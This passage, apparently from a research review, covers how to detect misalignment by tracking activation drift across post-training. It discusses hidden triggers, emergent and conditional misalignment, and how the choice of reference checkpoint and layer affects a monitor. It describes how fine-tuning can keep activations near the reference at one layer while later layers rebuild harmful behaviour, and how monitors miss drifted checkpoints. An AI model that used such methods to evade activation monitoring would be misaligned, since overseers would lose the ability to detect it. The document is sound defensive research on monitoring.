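In another test, Lu and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger of this kind. The model produced harmful responses 3.2% of the time without the trigger and 65.7% with it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model that expresses unusual views only if the user both asks about policy and claims to hold a federal position, so testing either condition alone doesn't reveal the behaviour. Models can also pick up triggers incidentally from their training data, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes. The paper warns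 that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave the misalignment hidden behind such triggers.

Behavioural tests can miss a change even when no rare trigger is involved, if their prompts cover the wrong subject. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on answers that were acceptable in their original setting, such as choosing farm animals for breeding by sex. On questions about gender equality among people, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. On a standard test for emergent misalignment, the same models' rate never exceeded 1.8%.

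The activations did move on the affected questions, in much the same way as on the training questions. The movement on general instructions and safety prompts was less similar to that on the training questions, so a monitor using only general prompts could miss the change. Bakman and colleagues produced similar failures in privacy and physical safety. The directions for the three kinds of misalignment were nearly at right angles to each other, so a frozen direction for one would barely detect the others.

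The choice of layer also matters, because a developer who checks activations only at a middle layer could miss a change that happens after it. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a model on data that included harmful examples while keeping its activations on harmful requests close to the frozen model's at one layer. Constraining any of the earlier layers they tried still left more than half of responses harmful, because later layers could rebuild what the constrained layer had blocked. Constraining the final layer reduced the share to 5.8%.

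### A study that counts both errors

A decisive study would train many pairs of copies of one reference model on the same prompts, with acceptable answers for one copy and harmful answers for the other. Some of the acceptable runs should move the activations as far as the harmful ones do, so that distance alone can't distinguish them. The experimenter would vary the share of harmful answers, as Kaplan did, and repeat each run with several seeds.

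A separate team would choose the behavioural tests and hide them from the people who build the monitor. The tests should include narrow subjects, hidden triggers and, for models that reason, answers with reasoning on and off. The monitor's prompts, layers and alarm threshold would have to be final before anyone saw the results.

The study would then report how many harmless runs set off an alarm and how many harmful runs did not. It should count runs, not checkpoints, which makes it expensive. If 20 independent harmless runs produced no alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, because

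0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

An intervention can test whether the movement affects behaviour. The experimenter adds the average shift caused by training to the reference model's activations and checks whether the new behaviour appears, using random vectors of the same length as a control. Bakman and colleagues did a version of this and found that adding the shift from their training questions made the original models give misaligned answers far more often than adding random vectors did.

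The reverse test would subtract the shift from the later model and see whether the behaviour disappears. If adding the shift produces the behaviour and subtracting it removes it, the movement deserves attention even when ordinary tests find no problem. If neither has an effect at realistic strengths, the average movement was probably a side effect of training, and the experimenter should look for the cause of any behavioural change in particular prompts or other layers.

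## Which checkpoint should be the reference?

To interpret a trait score of 2.6 after RL, a developer has to choose an earlier score to subtract from it. That score can come from the pretrained base or from a checkpoint that is already a working assistant. Most of the drift studies described so far use an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

With either kind of reference, subtracting the starting score makes every run begin at zero, so that zero is not evidence that nothing is wrong yet.

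### Distance from a pretrained base

A pretrained base model can continue a villain's speech as readily as a nurse's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a vast range of characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the base has no settled assistant values to drift from. Its average activation depends heavily on which characters the prompts suggest.

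Some steering results fit this account. *The Assistant Axis* took the direction for the default assistant from two instruction-tuned models and added it to the activations of their pretrained base models. The base models then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of human. The direction's association with being an AI apparently came from post-training.

Developers want post-training to move a model away from the base model, so a large distance from the base can indicate either success or failure. A model trained to refuse requests for weapons and one trained to fulfil them could both end up far from it. Distance from an aligned checkpoint is easier to interpret, because a developer who has tested that checkpoint and likes its behaviour has a reason to investigate any large movement.

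But comparing a model with an aligned checkpoint won't show what went wrong before that checkpoint. Bhatia et al. and Google DeepMind both found that SFT does much to set a model's values, so a developer who takes the reference after SFT may miss most of the change.

### How pretraining data shapes the finished assistant

A base model also depends on its developers' choices about pretraining data. If Galichin and colleagues are right that Qwen's pretraining included conversation data, a small distance between a Qwen base and its chat model may mean that the base had already learned some assistant behavior.

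Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, dispute the assumption that pretraining gives developers a "relatively neutral substrate". They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed mainly in their training data about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well or badly. The table shows how often each base model, prompted to act as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned one of two actions.

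| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version trained on text about misaligned AIs was the most misaligned before post-training, but ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one.

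A developer who judged these models by their change from the base would rank them in the wrong order. The ordinary version improved by 11 points but still finished 25 points behind the version with the aligned documents, which didn't improve. The base models were tested without that system prompt, so the 11 points probably overstate the effect of post-training. The experiment has only one pretraining run per version and measures choices between two prepared answers, but a 25-point gap is hard to dismiss.

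The timing of such data may matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents for a 3-billion-parameter model. One version was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in the last phase, and both received the same post-training. In moral dilemmas, the first version put truthfulness and justice first, while the second put learning and creativity first, as did models trained without the reflections.

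Tice and colleagues found a smaller difference. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 15.2% when they added their aligned documents only at the very end of pretraining and 13.2% when they added them throughout. Their documents covered the same scenarios as the test questions, whereas the dilemmas in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* were unlike anything in the training data. Late data may be enough to teach particular choices but not broader priorities.

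Post-training can also override what a base model has learned. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter, even when another choice is more profitable. They then taught the models the task using examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with profit-seeking ones cut this to 13%.

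The two models still discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in ordinary chat. The base model's training seems to matter most where post-training leaves a choice open, so a developer needs to know about both stages of training to predict how a model will behave.

### Matched checkpoints that respond differently

An SFT checkpoint that passes its tests may still carry an effect of pretraining that those tests don't detect. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo-2 1B model and trained each on a different kind of text. Each copy got 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the number the model had already seen. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. All six then received identical SFT.

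After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. The two were also close on general ability and instruction-following. The researchers then gave both the same further training, none of it aimed at safety, and measured how much each copy's refusal rate fell.

| Further training | Refusal lost after web text | Refusal lost after safety text |
|---|---|---|
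| DPO on general preferences | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| RL on finding greatest common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| RL on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

Both copies learned the RL tasks equally well, so the web-text copy's larger loss of refusal was not due to learning more. The result also held in a second model, Pythia 1B, where DPO removed 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. However, those two copies were less closely matched at the start.

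The protection depended on the safety text coming last. The researchers trained two copies on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. DPO then lowered refusal by an average of 21 points when the safety text came second and 36 when it came first. The advantage also shrank as the final 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining, from 9.1 points at 1% to 3.0 at 0.1%, which is within the variation between seeds, and about 0.5 at 0.01%. If the effect depends on this share, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text for the full effect. One drawback was that the safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests.

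This difference is hard to detect from the activations. In a check with one seed, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro measured how far DPO had moved each copy's activations on harmful prompts. The cosine distance was slightly smaller for the web-text copy (0.0187), which lost more refusal, than for the safety-text copy (0.0192). Projecting the activations onto a refusal direction did not cleanly separate the copies. A developer therefore can't assume that an alarm threshold calibrated on one SFT checkpoint will work for another that behaves the same way, and should record what data the reference model was trained on last in pretraining.

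### A reference that is already misaligned

If the reference model is misaligned, subtracting its scores makes the misalignment look like zero drift. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their trait-space monitor on runs that began with well-behaved models, then applied it to nine runs that began with misaligned ones. The monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint at every danger threshold they tried, from 5% to 30% misaligned answers.

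Recalibrating the monitor for these runs did not restore it. The threshold in the table determines both which checkpoints count as dangerous and when the alarm goes off.

| Danger threshold | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 19% | 19% | 53% |
| 22% | 21% | 10% |
| 25% | 37% | 7% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |

The best balance is at a threshold of 22%, up from the original 6%, but a monitor with that threshold treats a model as safe even if a fifth of its answers are misaligned. With only nine runs, the miss rate at 22% is also very uncertain (95% interval 0% to 53%). At the low thresholds a developer would want, the recalibrated monitor flags everything.

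The developer should therefore test a checkpoint's behaviour thoroughly before freezing it as the reference. If the checkpoint is misaligned, an earlier, better-aligned one would be a better reference, provided the readouts still work across the additional training.

### When the base has no chat template

Using the pretrained base as the reference creates a practical problem, because many readouts use the activation at the chat template's last marker before the reply, and most base models have no chat template. In their refusal experiment, Galichin and colleagues had to compare the chat model's activation at that marker with the base model's activation at a newline after the instruction. The base model may not be about to answer or refuse at the newline, as the chat model is at the marker.

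*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured how much the format matters by running eight instruction-tuned models with and without their templates and comparing them with their base models. The prompts invited the models to talk about themselves.

| Share of replies that | Base, plain text | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" | 12% | 36% | 53% |
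| Claim feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Changing the weights raised claims of feelings by 9.5 points, and adding the template lowered them by 14. A developer who compared only the base with the finished chat model would see a 4.5-point drop and conclude that post-training slightly reduced these claims.

The activations split similarly. Without its template, the instruction-tuned model's average activation was, on average, 38% of the way along the line from the base's to its own with the template. The other 62% of the apparent drift appeared only with the template. Some of it may reflect different wording, since each model processed its own replies. Maczan also didn't run the bases with a template, so we can't tell whether it would have affected them the same way.

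Giving the base model a chat template doesn't necessarily help. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. Qwen3-8B-Base comes with the chat model's template, so an experimenter can match the prompts token for token, but the template's special markers still affect the two models differently. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) measured how much these markers made a model favour a malicious instruction hidden in its input. The markers increased this preference by between 0.33 and 7.82 logits in the instruction-tuned models, but didn't increase it in any of the bases.

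Running both models on ordinary web text avoids the problem but misses much of what changed. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar activations on web text, but that their later layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction-following.

Another partial remedy is to match the wording. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes an extra test in which the instruction-tuned model kept its template but received questions phrased like the base model's. This removes the effect of phrasing but not that of the template. The most useful addition is Maczan's plain-text run of the post-trained model, because a developer can compare it directly with the base and then measure the effect of the template separately.

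### Small steps and opposite steps

Suppose a developer tracks one trait score through SFT, DPO and RL, and sets an alarm for any change of more than 0.5, up or down. In both runs in the table, the pretrained base scores 2.0, and all scores use the same frozen direction and prompt format.

| Run | Stage | Score | Change from the base | Change from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SFT | 2.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
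| A | DPO | 2.8 | **+0.8** | +0.4 |
| A | RL | 3.2 | **+1.2** | +0.4 |
| B | SFT | 2.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| B | DPO | 1.6 | −0.4 | **−0.8** |
| B | RL | 2.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

Bold marks the changes that raise an alarm. In run A, no single stage moves the score by more than 0.5, so comparing each checkpoint with the previous one never raises an alarm, although the total change is 1.2. In run B, the steps cancel, so comparing each checkpoint with the base never raises an alarm, and only comparison with the previous checkpoint detects the large change during DPO.

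Run B's final score of 2.0 doesn't mean that the model has returned to its starting state. Other traits may have changed, and the model may respond differently to later training than the starting model would. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's matched checkpoints differed in this way.

With a frozen direction, it is easy to keep both references, because the developer can store every checkpoint's score and subtract whichever one is needed. Distances between successive checkpoints can't be combined this way, because they don't record which way each step went. Three steps of length 0.4 produce a total displacement of 1.2 if they all go the same way, but only √3 × 0.4, or about 0.69, if they are at right angles to each other. The developer therefore has to keep the base's activations on the test prompts to measure displacement or CKA from the base, and has to keep the base's weights to train a crosscoder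 or try new prompts later.

The two comparisons also need separate thresholds, because accumulated harmless drift would eventually push the total past a limit that suits a single stage.

A developer who runs all of post-training should keep both the pretrained base and a well-tested assistant checkpoint. The assistant checkpoint is the better reference for alarms during later training, because its prompts have the same format and the model has changed less since that checkpoint, so its readouts are more likely to stay valid. The base is needed to study what SFT did, but frozen readouts seem to degrade most during SFT, so tests of the model's answers should count for more at that stage.

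Someone who briefly fine-tunes a downloaded chat model can usually use that model as the only reference, after testing it. If they keep updating it, they should compare each new version with both the original download and the previous version, or they could miss a slow change like the one in run A.
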